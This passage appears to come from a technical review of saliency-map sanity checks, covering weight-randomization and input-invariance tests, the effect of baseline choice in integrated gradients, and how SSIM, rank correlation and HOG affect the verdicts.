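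In another experiment, they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the input units in a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content. According to Zheng and colleagues, the rank-1 theory predicts that changing the upper layers cannot alter a map. But deleting so many weights can easily create columns that are zero or orthogonal, and the rank-1 theorem excludes both cases.

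A third experiment tested a rival explanation by Binder et al., that the insensitivity comes from a few large activations that dominate the network before and after randomization. Zheng and colleagues computed maps using only the largest tenth or only the smallest tenth of the active units in a layer. The two maps differed for layers near the input but became the same for higher layers, so the effect does not require large activations, at least in the upper part of VGG-16.

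Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps should be read as the input information the network uses in its decision, not as importance scores. This is hard to accept without further evidence, because their first theorem implies that a random network's map contains nearly the whole image. Such a network's decision is arbitrary, so a bird appearing in a map does not show that the decision depended on the bird.

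### Replies from the defenders of LRP

Supporters of LRP have often pointed to its theoretical basis, deep Taylor decomposition. This method starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in a small region around any input. If $\tilde{x}$ is another point in that region, called the root point, then

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \nabla f(\tilde{x})\cdot(x-\tilde{x})$$

and each feature's term in the product is its relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this step to one layer after another instead of the whole network at once.

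Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that deep Taylor decomposition gives a result of the form gradient times input if the root points stay the same for small changes in a layer's input. If the root points vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any map, because each step down differentiates the relevance from the layer above. That relevance itself contains a root point, so the way the point varies affects the result. The $z^+$ rule gives different maps from gradient times input, so the theory cannot single it out as the correct rule.

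Sixt and Landgraf also proved that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. The function $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ shows why. At $x=3$ the output is 2. With the root point 1.5, the formula adds the output there, 0.5, to the slope of 1 times the distance of 1.5, which gives the correct value of 2. With the root point 0.5, both the output and the slope are zero, so the formula gives 0. In a small multilayer perceptron, they found that a substantial number of inputs had root points outside the valid region.

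Another reply is to use different rules in different layers. In 2019 Kohlbrenner and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop LRP, recommended the basic rule for the fully connected layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule for the convolutional ones, and reported better sensitivity to the class. This fits the rank-1 result, because the basic rule keeps negative relevance in the layers where mixing is fastest.

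Sixt and colleagues tested this combination with $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$. On VGG-16 the maps changed after randomization, so the reply is partly right. However, it was mostly the brightness of whole regions that changed, while the fine detail within each region stayed the same. Convergence began as soon as the signal reached the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50 the combination did not help because the network has only one fully connected layer. Below it, an averaging layer sends the same signal to every position, and the positive rule then mixes the positions of the small 7 by 7 grid.

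Two other proposals compare the chosen class with the alternatives. Contrastive LRP, from Gu and colleagues in 2018, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. If the two maps are almost identical, the result shows only the small differences between them. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, from Zhang and colleagues in the same year, adds negative weights to the rule for the last fully connected layer. This makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues expect the gain to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers, because the rules for the earlier layers are unchanged.

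In 2022, Arras and colleagues argued that deep Taylor decomposition does not have the problems that Sixt and colleagues had reported. Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce that work and were not convinced. They saw their attempt as an example of how hard it is to judge the quality of explanations by experiment.

LRP's developers have since put more emphasis on relevance inside the network. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) uses LRP to score the channels of hidden layers, then draws a separate map for each important channel. It chooses example images by relevance rather than activation because relevance is directly linked to the prediction. The rank-1 result is a smaller problem for the channel scores than for the pixel maps, because relevance in a late layer has passed through only a few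 matrices. It can still differ between classes there, even if those differences would disappear by the time the signal reached the pixels.

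## Do the maps stay the same when nothing relevant has changed?

Randomizing a network's weights changes what it computes, so its saliency maps should change too. The converse test makes a change that doesn't affect the network's predictions and checks whether the maps stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed one such test a year before the randomization tests. The test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network so that its outputs do not change. The map should then stay the same too, a requirement the paper calls input invariance. A map that changes must partly reflect how the pixels are encoded rather than how the network behaves.

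### Shifting the input and correcting the bias

A unit in the first layer computes $z = w\cdot x + b_1$. If we add the same list of numbers $m$ to every image, the sum changes by $w\cdot m$, so we subtract that amount from the bias:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m$$

$$w\cdot(x+m) + b_2 = w\cdot x + w\cdot m + b_1 - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b_1$$

Every first-layer unit then has the same activation as before, and so does every unit in the layers above. The two networks have the same weights and differ only in their first-layer biases.

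Take a linear model with weights $(2,-1)$, bias 0 and input $(1,1)$, whose output is 1. If we add 1 to both pixels and change the bias to $0 - (2-1) = -1$ to compensate, the input becomes $(2,2)$ and the output is still $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$. The gradient is $(2,-1)$ in both cases, but gradient times input changes from $(2,-1)$ to $(4,-2)$. The original scores add up to the output, but the new ones add up to 2 because gradient times input leaves out the bias.

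The usual rescaling of heatmaps would hide this change, since the second map is exactly twice the first. The change is visible with the input $(1,0)$, where gradient times input goes from $(2,0)$ to $(4,-1)$, so the second pixel's score is no longer zero.

The numbers in $m$ may differ from pixel to pixel but must be the same for every image. A convolutional filter has a single bias for all positions, so its bias can correct only a uniform shift, and not at borders padded with zeros. For other shifts, one can subtract $m$ from the image before the first layer. Kindermans and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by using a fully connected network.

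The two networks here give different outputs for the same input values, and agree only when the second receives the shifted image. The requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues that networks with equal outputs receive equal maps therefore does not cover this case.

### Which maps changed

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, with pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. In another experiment, they added a checkerboard image to every digit. The maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet stayed the same in both experiments because none of these methods uses the pixel values directly. PatternNet is a relative of PatternAttribution that sends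 its estimated patterns back in place of the weights.

| Method | Uniform shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Changes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero root point (LRP) | Changes | Changes |
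| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution root point | Same map | Same map |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with whichever method produced the maps it averaged.

Guided backpropagation passes this test, although it failed the weight randomization test. Its backward pass uses only weights and activations, which are the same in both networks. A method that always returned a blank image would also pass, so this test is useful only alongside one in which the map should change.

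The two baselines for integrated gradients give different results because only one shifts with the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues defined the black baseline as an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which fell from 0 to −1 with the shift. The zero baseline stayed at zero, which means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two maps made with it compare the digit with different images.

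For deep Taylor decomposition, the rule that passes relevance $R$ from a unit to its inputs is

$$R_{\text{lower}} = \frac{w\odot(x-x_0)}{w\cdot x}\,R$$

where $x_0$ is the root point. LRP's basic rule sets $x_0=0$. In the linear model with the input $(1,0)$, it gives $(2,0)$ before the shift and about $(2.67,-0.67)$ after it. The total stays at 2, but the shares change. PatternAttribution uses $x_0 = x - a\,(w\cdot x)$, where $a$ is the unit's pattern. The pixel values then cancel out and leave $R_{\text{lower}} = (w\odot a)\,R$. In the linear case $a$ depends on the data only through their covariance, which does not change when every image moves by the same amount.

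### Choosing a shift that draws a cat

Someone who controls the shift can also choose what appears in the map. Let $\hat{s}$ be the desired map for one image $x$. Kindermans and colleagues calculated the shift as

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1(x)/\partial x} - x$$

dividing entry by entry. The shifted image is then $\hat{s}$ divided by the gradient, so multiplying it by the gradient gives exactly $\hat{s}$. To obtain the map $(1,3)$ in the linear model with input $(1,1)$, the shift has to be $(0.5,-3)-(1,1) = (-0.5,-4)$. The corrected bias is −3 and the output is still $1+3-3=1$, but gradient times input now gives $(1,3)$.

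They used a hand-drawn cat for $\hat{s}$ and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel so that the digit remained visible. Otherwise, the map would have shown only the cat. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with both the zero and the black baseline. PatternAttribution's map did not change.

This manipulation requires control of both the preprocessing and the network, and anyone looking at the heatmap would notice a cat on a handwritten digit. Kindermans and colleagues worried more about audio and language, where people cannot easily check an explanation by eye and could miss an accidental distortion.

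### Moving the baseline with the data

The main reply is that the baseline is an input too, so it should receive the same shift as the others. In the linear model the baseline $(0,0)$ becomes $(1,1)$, and integrated gradients returns

$$\big((2,2)-(1,1)\big)\odot(2,-1) = (2,-1)$$

as it did before the shift. With the baseline left at $(0,0)$ it would return $(4,-2)$.

The same holds for any network and any shift. The difference between input and baseline is $(x+m)-(\bar{x}+m) = x-\bar{x}$. Each point on the path between them also moves by $m$, and the second network's gradient there equals the first network's gradient at the original point. Both factors in the formula for integrated gradients are therefore unchanged, so neither the checkerboard nor the cat can appear in the map.

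This result is older than the objection. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved it for a family of cost-sharing methods that includes the one on which integrated gradients is based. They called the property affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write it as

$$A(x,\bar{x},f) = A\big(T(x),\,T(\bar{x}),\,f\circ T^{-1}\big)$$

where $A$ is the saliency method and $T$ multiplies one input by a constant and adds another. They give the example of converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which should not affect how much credit the temperature receives. The axiom applies $T$ to the baseline as well, so it takes the reply for granted.

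Rescaling an input can also change a saliency map. If we multiply the second input of the linear model by 10 and divide its weight by 10, the gradient changes from $(2,-1)$ to $(2,-0.1)$, while gradient times input is still $(2,-1)$. So a change of unit alters the plain gradient but not gradient times input, while a shift does the opposite. Neither change affects integrated gradients if its baseline is shifted and rescaled along with the input. The choice of unit is usually harmless for images, because software tends to rescale all pixels together, but it can matter for a table that combines ages in years with incomes in dollars.

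Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the experiment and argued that letting the black baseline adapt while the zero baseline stays fixed "lacks fairness". When Tan moved the zero baseline too, the map matched the original after a uniform shift but not after a cross-shaped one. Tan concluded that a non-uniform shift creates an entirely new model, whose explanations cannot match the old ones.

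The derivation above contradicts that conclusion. For example, shifting by $(1,0)$ in the linear model gives the input $(2,1)$ and the baseline $(1,0)$, and the map is still $(2,-1)$. The failure must therefore come from some detail of the experiment. Tan's supporting evidence is a curve showing how uncertain the model is about images filled with a single pixel value. The curve does not cover a baseline that contains a cross, because such a baseline has more than one pixel value.

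### Which baseline should one move?

Moving the baseline with the input answers the objection to integrated gradients, but it doesn't determine which baseline to start from. In the linear model with the input $(1,1)$, a black baseline $(0,0)$ gives the map $(2,-1)$, a white baseline $(1,1)$ gives $(0,0)$, and a baseline of $(0.5,0)$, which might be the average training image, gives $(1,-1)$. All three maps stay the same under any shift if their baselines move with it, so the constant-shift test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

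A user may have only the second network and its data, with no record of any shift. A baseline calculated from the data can still adjust to a shift automatically, though not always correctly.

| Baseline | Follows a uniform shift? | Follows a checkerboard shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every pixel | No | No |
| The dataset's smallest value at every pixel | Yes | No |
| A blurred copy of the image | Yes | No, because blurring smooths out the checkerboard |
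| Each pixel's own average or smallest value | Yes | Yes |

Kindermans and colleagues acknowledged that normalizing the data to cancel the shift would have let many of the methods pass. They considered this a case-by-case solution, since other transformations would need other corrections. The software library Quantus includes their test with a default shift of −1, but accepts only constant shifts. An analyst who uses it could therefore approve a black baseline that would have failed with the checkerboard shift.

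*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that the choice of baseline has large effects. It compares three baselines for integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures using DiffID, a score on which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The zero image, which follows no shift, scored worst, but the blurred copy scored best even though it fails the checkerboard test, so DiffID and the shift tests can disagree. The zero image remains common, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, uses it.

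Attributions can also be averaged over many baselines, as in expected gradients, which Sarpong and Commey note keeps completeness and the other main axioms of integrated gradients. If the baselines are training images, a change applied to the whole dataset also applies to them. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for treating all baselines as equally informative, and proposes weighting them. Someone still has to decide which images to include and how to weight them.

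For the baseline, Tan searches for the input that makes the model's class probabilities as even as possible. If there is only one such input and the search finds it, this baseline follows every shift of the inputs, including the non-uniform ones for which Tan thought it would fail. In Tan's evaluation on MNIST with a fully connected network, it had an average score of 0.321, compared with 0.272 for the zero baseline and 0.250 for the black one. However, the evaluation favours Tan's baseline because it replaces pixels with values from that same baseline and measures how uncertain the model becomes. On CIFAR-10, two baselines made of random noise did slightly better than Tan's.

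The objection therefore applies to the method's baseline rather than to the method. A pixel's contribution is undefined until someone chooses what to compare the pixel with, and no property of the network determines that choice.

### Other changes that should make no difference

Later tests apply the same idea to other transformations. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, studied networks whose predictions do not change when the input undergoes a symmetry, such as moving a heartbeat recording along in time. The map should then move in the same way. They score this by averaging over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of symmetries:

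$$\text{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \cos\big(M(gx),\,gM(x)\big)$$

A value of 1 means that the map always moves with the input. Gradient-based methods provably achieve this if each symmetry only rearranges the input's entries and leaves the baseline unchanged. A black image meets the second condition because it stays the same when moved sideways. Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, did not reach 1. Its map for one picture of a T-shirt changed after a translation, although the predicted probability stayed exactly the same. As in the constant-shift test, the baseline has to undergo the same transformation as the input.

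The guarantee requires exact symmetry. Saliency maps scored substantially lower with image classifiers that were only approximately symmetric. During training, one such network's predictions stayed almost invariant, but its gradients did not.

Another test is to keep the input fixed and change the network without changing the function it computes. Suppose a ReLU unit feeds the logit with weight 1. If we replace it with two copies that have outgoing weights of 3 and −2, the network computes the same function and the true gradient is unchanged. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal, so when the unit is active, its contribution to the guided backpropagation map triples. Kindermans and colleagues wrote that neither the gradient nor guided backpropagation would be invariant between networks with different weights but identical predictions. If "predictions" means the logits, this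 is right about guided backpropagation but wrong about the gradient, which depends only on the function, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) applies this kind of test to gradients with respect to a network's weights, which engineers use to decide which parts to prune, or remove. In a transformer, multiplying one attention matrix by a constant and dividing its partner by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. Across 66 tests on language classifiers, the three highest-ranked attention heads before and after such a change typically had only one in common. In the most extreme case, two versions of a classifier that made identical predictions before pruning had accuracies of 50.92 and 94.84 per cent afterwards. Gradients with respect to the input, which saliency maps use, did not have this problem.

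The plain gradient does fail this test if only the probabilities have to stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. For example, adding $10x_2$ to every logit changes a class's gradient from $(2,-1)$ to $(2,9)$. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by modifying a convolutional network so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer while its probabilities stay the same.

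Whether this counts against the gradient depends on which output the map is meant to explain. The logit does depend more strongly on $x_2$ than before, so its gradient is correct. But that gradient would mislead a user who sees only probabilities. The gradient of the log-probability, or of the difference between two logits, avoids this problem because the added function cancels out.

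## Does the verdict depend on how two maps are compared?

Every test so far ends by comparing two maps, and the result can depend on how they are compared. In the 2018 cascade on Inception v3, the signed rank correlations for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all followed the same curve. Yet Adebayo and colleagues classed only the gradient as a clear pass, because the maps of the other two methods stayed similar by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. They also found Grad-CAM's maps sensitive to the weights, even though its SSIM curve lies at the top of the plot, next to that of guided backpropagation.

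### What each score responds to

Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, so taking absolute values first can change the result. For example, the maps $(4,3,-2,-1)$ and $(4,-3,2,-1)$ have identical absolute values, so their absolute rank correlation is 1. With signs kept, the pixels rank 1, 2, 4, 3 in the first map and 1, 4, 2, 3 in the second. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is $1-48/60=0.2$. The absolute correlation does not reflect that the second pixel changed from supporting the class to being the strongest evidence against it.

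SSIM compares the maps one small window at a time and averages the results. For windows $A$ and $B$ at the same position, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The fraction with the means is the level term, and the fraction with the covariance is the pattern term. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominators away from zero. *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) gives the range of SSIM as −1 to 1. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it as 0 to 1, which leaves out the negative values that can occur when one map reverses the other's pattern.

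Unlike a rank correlation, SSIM depends on scale. If randomization shrinks every score to 40 per cent of its old value, the Spearman correlation is still 1, but SSIM falls to about 0.48, because each of its two fractions falls to about 0.69 (ignoring the constants). A change in scale may also have lowered SSIM in *Hidden Monotonicity*, if the researchers compared unscaled maps. SplitLRP's maps barely changed as measured by HOG and Spearman, but their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. The plain gradient's SSIM was not much lower, at 0.353, but its HOG score was 0.188, compared with SplitLRP's 0.99.

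SSIM between a map and its sign-reversed copy can be close to −1 or close to +1 in a given window, depending on the window's mean. If the mean is zero, the pattern term is close to −1 and so is SSIM. If the mean and variance are both 1, the pattern term and the term that compares means are both close to −1, so their product is close to +1.

SSIM is also close to 1 wherever both maps are blank, because only the constants remain in the formula. An enlarged Grad-CAM map hardly varies within a window five pixels wide, so two such maps can have a high SSIM in most windows even if their brightest regions differ. This may explain Grad-CAM's high curve.

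HOG software usually counts an edge the same way whether the map gets brighter or darker across it, so a map and its negative have the same histograms. In *Playing the network backward*, maps from LIME and KernelSHAP kept a HOG score near 0.86 after randomization, although their rank correlation was low. Both methods usually score whole segments of an image instead of single pixels. The borders between segments don't depend on the network, which probably kept the HOG score high.

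### The dispute over signs

In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues found high rank correlations for integrated gradients after randomization. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied that these correlations came from taking absolute values and from including pixels whose attributions the black baseline forces to zero. They tested only integrated gradients, on 50 MNIST images.

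Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline all those pixels score zero in every network. In an absolute ranking, they tie for the lowest rank in both maps. Suppose a fraction $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated. The variance of the tied ranks then gives, for a large image,

$$\rho=\frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

The rank correlation is 0 when the maps share no zeros, about 0.86 when half the pixels are zero in both, and about 0.98 when 80 per cent are. A simulation by Sundararajan and Taly also gave a correlation above 0.8 with half the pixels at zero. If the scores keep their signs, the zeros rank between the negative and positive scores, and they don't raise the correlation when the signs are balanced.

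Their results for the cascade depended heavily on which scores they compared.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute, only pixels that are not black in the image | Levels off near 0.4 |
| Signed, all pixels | Falls to 0.0 |

The remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from the image. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digit by two unrelated random vectors, the absolute scores of the non-black pixels had an average correlation of 0.424. The maps from the trained and random networks were therefore no more alike than this multiplication alone would make them.

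*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a model like the weather forecaster GraphCast, uses Pearson correlation for a similar reason. Most of the scores are almost zero, and these would raise the Spearman correlation without meaning anything. The paper also compares each map with the input, since the maps from the trained and random models may resemble each other only because both resemble the input.

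Sundararajan and Taly also displayed positive and negative scores separately. As the cascade progressed, parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign, and strokes that had been highlighted in full on the original map broke into disconnected pieces. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero, but rescaling each heatmap hides this change. The falling sum is weaker evidence of sensitivity than the changing signs, because by completeness it equals the difference between two logits, and random weights with a standard deviation of only 0.01 tend to produce small logits. Larger random weights could have produced a larger sum.

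Adebayo and colleagues responded in the conference paper by reporting both versions of the rank correlation and showing signed maps in two colours. They confirmed that the signed correlation fell, but argued that someone looking at the maps may still not notice that the network has changed. The two groups agree about the numbers but disagree about whether to judge a saliency map by its scores or by how it looks. Neither group tested viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that how people interpret the difference needed more work.

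Whether to keep the signs depends on what they mean for the method:

- In integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, a positive score counts towards the class and a negative one against it, relative to the baseline. Absolute values mix the two kinds of evidence.
- The plain gradient's sign can depend on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, so someone who only wants to find influential pixels can ignore it.
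- Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes negative scores, and VarGrad's variances are never negative, so signed and absolute comparisons give the same result.

It makes sense to compare the maps in the form people will use. A single-colour heatmap hides changes of sign, so those changes cannot help its users. But if a program adds up the signed scores, the absolute correlation misses changes that affect the result.

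### Why random noise gets the best score

In the 2018 calibration, gradient maps scored close to zero for similarity to random noise. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also scored within 0.005 of zero. Adebayo and colleagues ran these comparisons to check that a high score indicates real similarity. But in a randomization test, a low score counts in a method's favour, so a method that returned fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect result.

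Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved this for SSIM. Their theorem concerns patches at the same position in two maps, one from the original network and one from the randomized network. It holds the means of the patches fixed and assumes that their covariance is not negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

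$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The bound holds because setting the covariance to zero reduces the numerator of the pattern term to $C_2$ without changing the denominator. The level term cannot exceed 1 in size because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|\le\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. With $C_2=0.0036$, a common value for maps that run from −1 to 1, and variances of 0.1, the bound is 0.018.

If the covariance can be negative, absolute SSIM reaches zero at $\sigma_{AB}=-C_2/2$, so noise no longer gives the exact minimum, though it comes very close. The proof also puts expected values into the formula, whereas software uses the actual pixels. In a window of 25 pixels, two patches of independent noise can easily have a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. These values largely cancel in the average over thousands of windows, which fits the near-zero scores in the 2018 calibration.

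Noisy saliency methods benefit from the same effect. Suppose a map consists of a bird's outline, which is the same for every network, plus noise that differs between networks. If the outline has variance $s$ and the noise has variance $n$, the correlation between the maps from the trained and random networks is

$$\frac{s}{s+n}$$

Without noise, the correlation is 1. It falls to 0.5 when the noise has the same variance as the outline, and to 0.1 when the noise has nine times that variance. With enough noise, the method appears to pass the sanity check even though the outline doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

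Binder and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. Gradient times input is noisy for the same reason. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are less noisy because they average many gradients. Averaging out the noise before comparing maps would reduce the advantage that noisy methods have. Binder and colleagues also proved that Spearman correlation has the same weakness as SSIM, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem.

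The theorem does not show that the gradient passed only because of noise. In a linear model, the gradient map contains no noise of this kind and changes because the weights have changed. The theorem also gives no reason to discount the failures of other methods, because independent noise makes maps less alike and so cannot explain a high similarity. Binder and colleagues separately object to how the test randomizes the network. They still accept the scores as evidence of whether randomization affects a map at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

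*qZACH-ViT* shows how much such rankings can depend on the measure. Of the six methods it tested, integrated gradients changed the most by cosine similarity (0.628) but the second least by overlap between the top tenth of patches (0.225). RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, barely changed by cosine similarity (0.999) but changed the most by overlap (0.096). The paper calls integrated gradients the most sensitive method on all four of its measures, but its own overlap and rank-correlation figures contradict this.

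### Putting both maps on the same scale

SSIM depends on scale, so Adebayo and colleagues first normalized each map to lie between −1 and 1. They acknowledged that this can hide properties such as the sum of the integrated gradients scores, but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the maps.

Binder and colleagues consider division by the largest absolute value suitable for display but not for measuring similarity. The largest value is unstable, and for normally distributed scores it tends to keep growing with the number of pixels. They divide instead by the square root of the average squared score (the second moment):

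$$A'_{hw}=\frac{A_{hw}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. Suppose all 10,000 scores in a map have size 1, and one of them then rises to 10. Division by the maximum shrinks every other score to a tenth of its previous size, while division by the root of the second moment shrinks them by only half a per cent.

An extreme pixel can therefore affect SSIM across the whole map. If it shrinks the other scores tenfold, a variance of 0.1 becomes 0.001, and the bound in the theorem rises from 0.018 to 0.64. Even unrelated patches can then have a high SSIM.

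Binder and colleagues chose the second moment over the standard deviation because zero in these maps always means no contribution to the prediction. The standard deviation measures distance from the map's average, which has no fixed meaning.

After this normalization, the mean squared difference between two maps is simply

$$\text{MSE}=2-2\cos(A,B)$$

The measure is 0 for identical maps, 2 for maps with a cosine similarity of zero and 4 for exact opposites. Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients. They read this as a possible sign of noise, though maps that had changed for good reason could give the same value.

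Dividing a map by a positive number doesn't change its rank, Pearson or cosine correlation with another map, but other kinds of normalization can. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares saliency maps with records of where people looked, turns every map into a probability distribution. It warns that this conversion determines which properties of a map the comparison can take into account. A probability distribution has no negative values and adds up to 1, so the conversion loses any negative signs in the original scores, as well as their total.

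Researchers must decide whether a map whose signs have all reversed counts as changed. To count reversed LRP maps as unchanged, Sixt and colleagues calculated SSIM for both the new map and its negative and kept the higher value. This slightly raises the average score for unrelated maps, because the higher of two chance results tends to be above zero. The correction would be wrong for integrated gradients, because reversing the signs turns evidence for the class into evidence against it.

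### What a report should state

Published descriptions sometimes leave out even the basic choice of score. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes the similarity in its randomization test as the rank correlation "or Pearson correlation coefficient", so readers cannot tell which one its plot shows. To reproduce a verdict, another researcher needs to know:

- which logit the maps explain, how the colour channels become one score per pixel, and whether the scores keep their signs;
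- how the researchers normalized the maps;
- which similarity score they used and with what settings, such as the window and constants for SSIM or the cell size for HOG;
- how they handled pixels that are zero in both maps, reversed maps and constant maps, for which a rank correlation is undefined (*Playing the network backward* counts their similarity as 0);
- how many images and random draws they used, and how much the results varied. *GNN-VIEW* used five random seeds, and Sixt and colleagues gave 99 per cent confidence intervals for 200 images.

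The score expected from unrelated maps is just as important, and it isn't always obvious. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) studies how storing a network's numbers less precisely affects its maps. Besides SSIM, it uses a score based on the top 20 per cent of pixels in each map, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. For two unrelated maps, about 4 per cent of all pixels would be in both sets and about 36 per cent in at least one, so the expected score is 0.11 rather than 0.20. For methods that multiply by the input, the score expected from noise is too low a reference point. It is better to compare two maps made by multiplying the same image by different random vectors, as Sundararajan and Taly did.

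As in the label randomization test, the similarity between maps from two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights can serve as an upper reference point. If the maps from a trained and a random network are just as similar, the method has clearly failed. A score between the two reference points shows that the map depends partly on the learned weights, but the map's purpose determines how much dependence is enough.

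## Does failing the test show that a method is bad, or passing that it is good?

The weight randomization test assumes that the correct map for a trained network differs from the correct map for a random one. If the two correct maps are similar, even a perfect method will seem to fail. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this can happen in practice because the images often show a single object. Binder and colleagues attribute the problem to the randomization, which can leave much of a network's behaviour unchanged.

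### When both networks should highlight the same object

An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A network that recognises digits has to use the strokes, but a random network's output may also depend mainly on them, since nothing else in the image varies. The correct maps for both networks could then highlight the digit. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, because many show one object near the centre.

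Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The task, meaning a set of images with their labels, has one arrow to the trained network and another to the test image. The network and the image each have an arrow to the saliency map. Two routes therefore connect the network with the map. One is the direct arrow, and the other is a "back-door path" that runs from the network back to the task, then through the image to the map. To separate the two, they compare the maps task by task and average the differences:

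$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,\big(M_t(x)-M_0(x)\big)$$

Here $M_t(x)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, $M_0(x)$ is the map from a random network, and $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from task $t$. The 2018 experiments correspond to a version of this formula with only natural tasks, such as recognising digits.

Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, but the term doesn't quite fit because the test gives both networks the same image, which already blocks the back-door path. The task matters because it determines how much the two correct maps differ. When the correct maps may be similar, Yona and Greenfeld recommend choosing a task for which they clearly differ, and this advice doesn't depend on the causal graph.

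### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld designed three sets of images in which part of the picture is irrelevant or the label depends on something unusual. They tested the plain gradient, which had passed the test in 2018, and guided backpropagation, which had failed it.

For the first set, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half, and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. The guided backpropagation map of a complete digit now differed clearly between the trained and the random network.

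Under their formula, this counts as a pass. Suppose ordinary digit recognition and the new task are equally likely. Only half of the images in the new task are complete, so a complete digit has a two-thirds probability of coming from digit recognition and a one-third probability of coming from the new task. The difference between the guided maps is about zero for digit recognition and large for the new task, so the weighted sum is not zero. This standard is lenient, because a method can pass if its map changes on one task, no matter how many other tasks leave the map unchanged.

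The second set consists of MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to identify the digit, each with a test accuracy of 0.99. The maps from both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

For the third set, they took 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs from ten classes, split into two groups. Each picture combined a photograph from the first group, such as an espresso, with one from the second, such as a baboon, in random positions. The label was always the class from the first group, so the network had to learn to ignore the other photograph. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 until its test accuracy was around 0.77, compared with 0.2 for guessing among the five labels. Both methods' maps then highlighted only the espresso. The maps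 from a random ResNet-18, and from the pretrained one before fine-tuning, covered both photographs.

These results show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But the only evidence is example pictures, which don't show how much or how often the maps changed.

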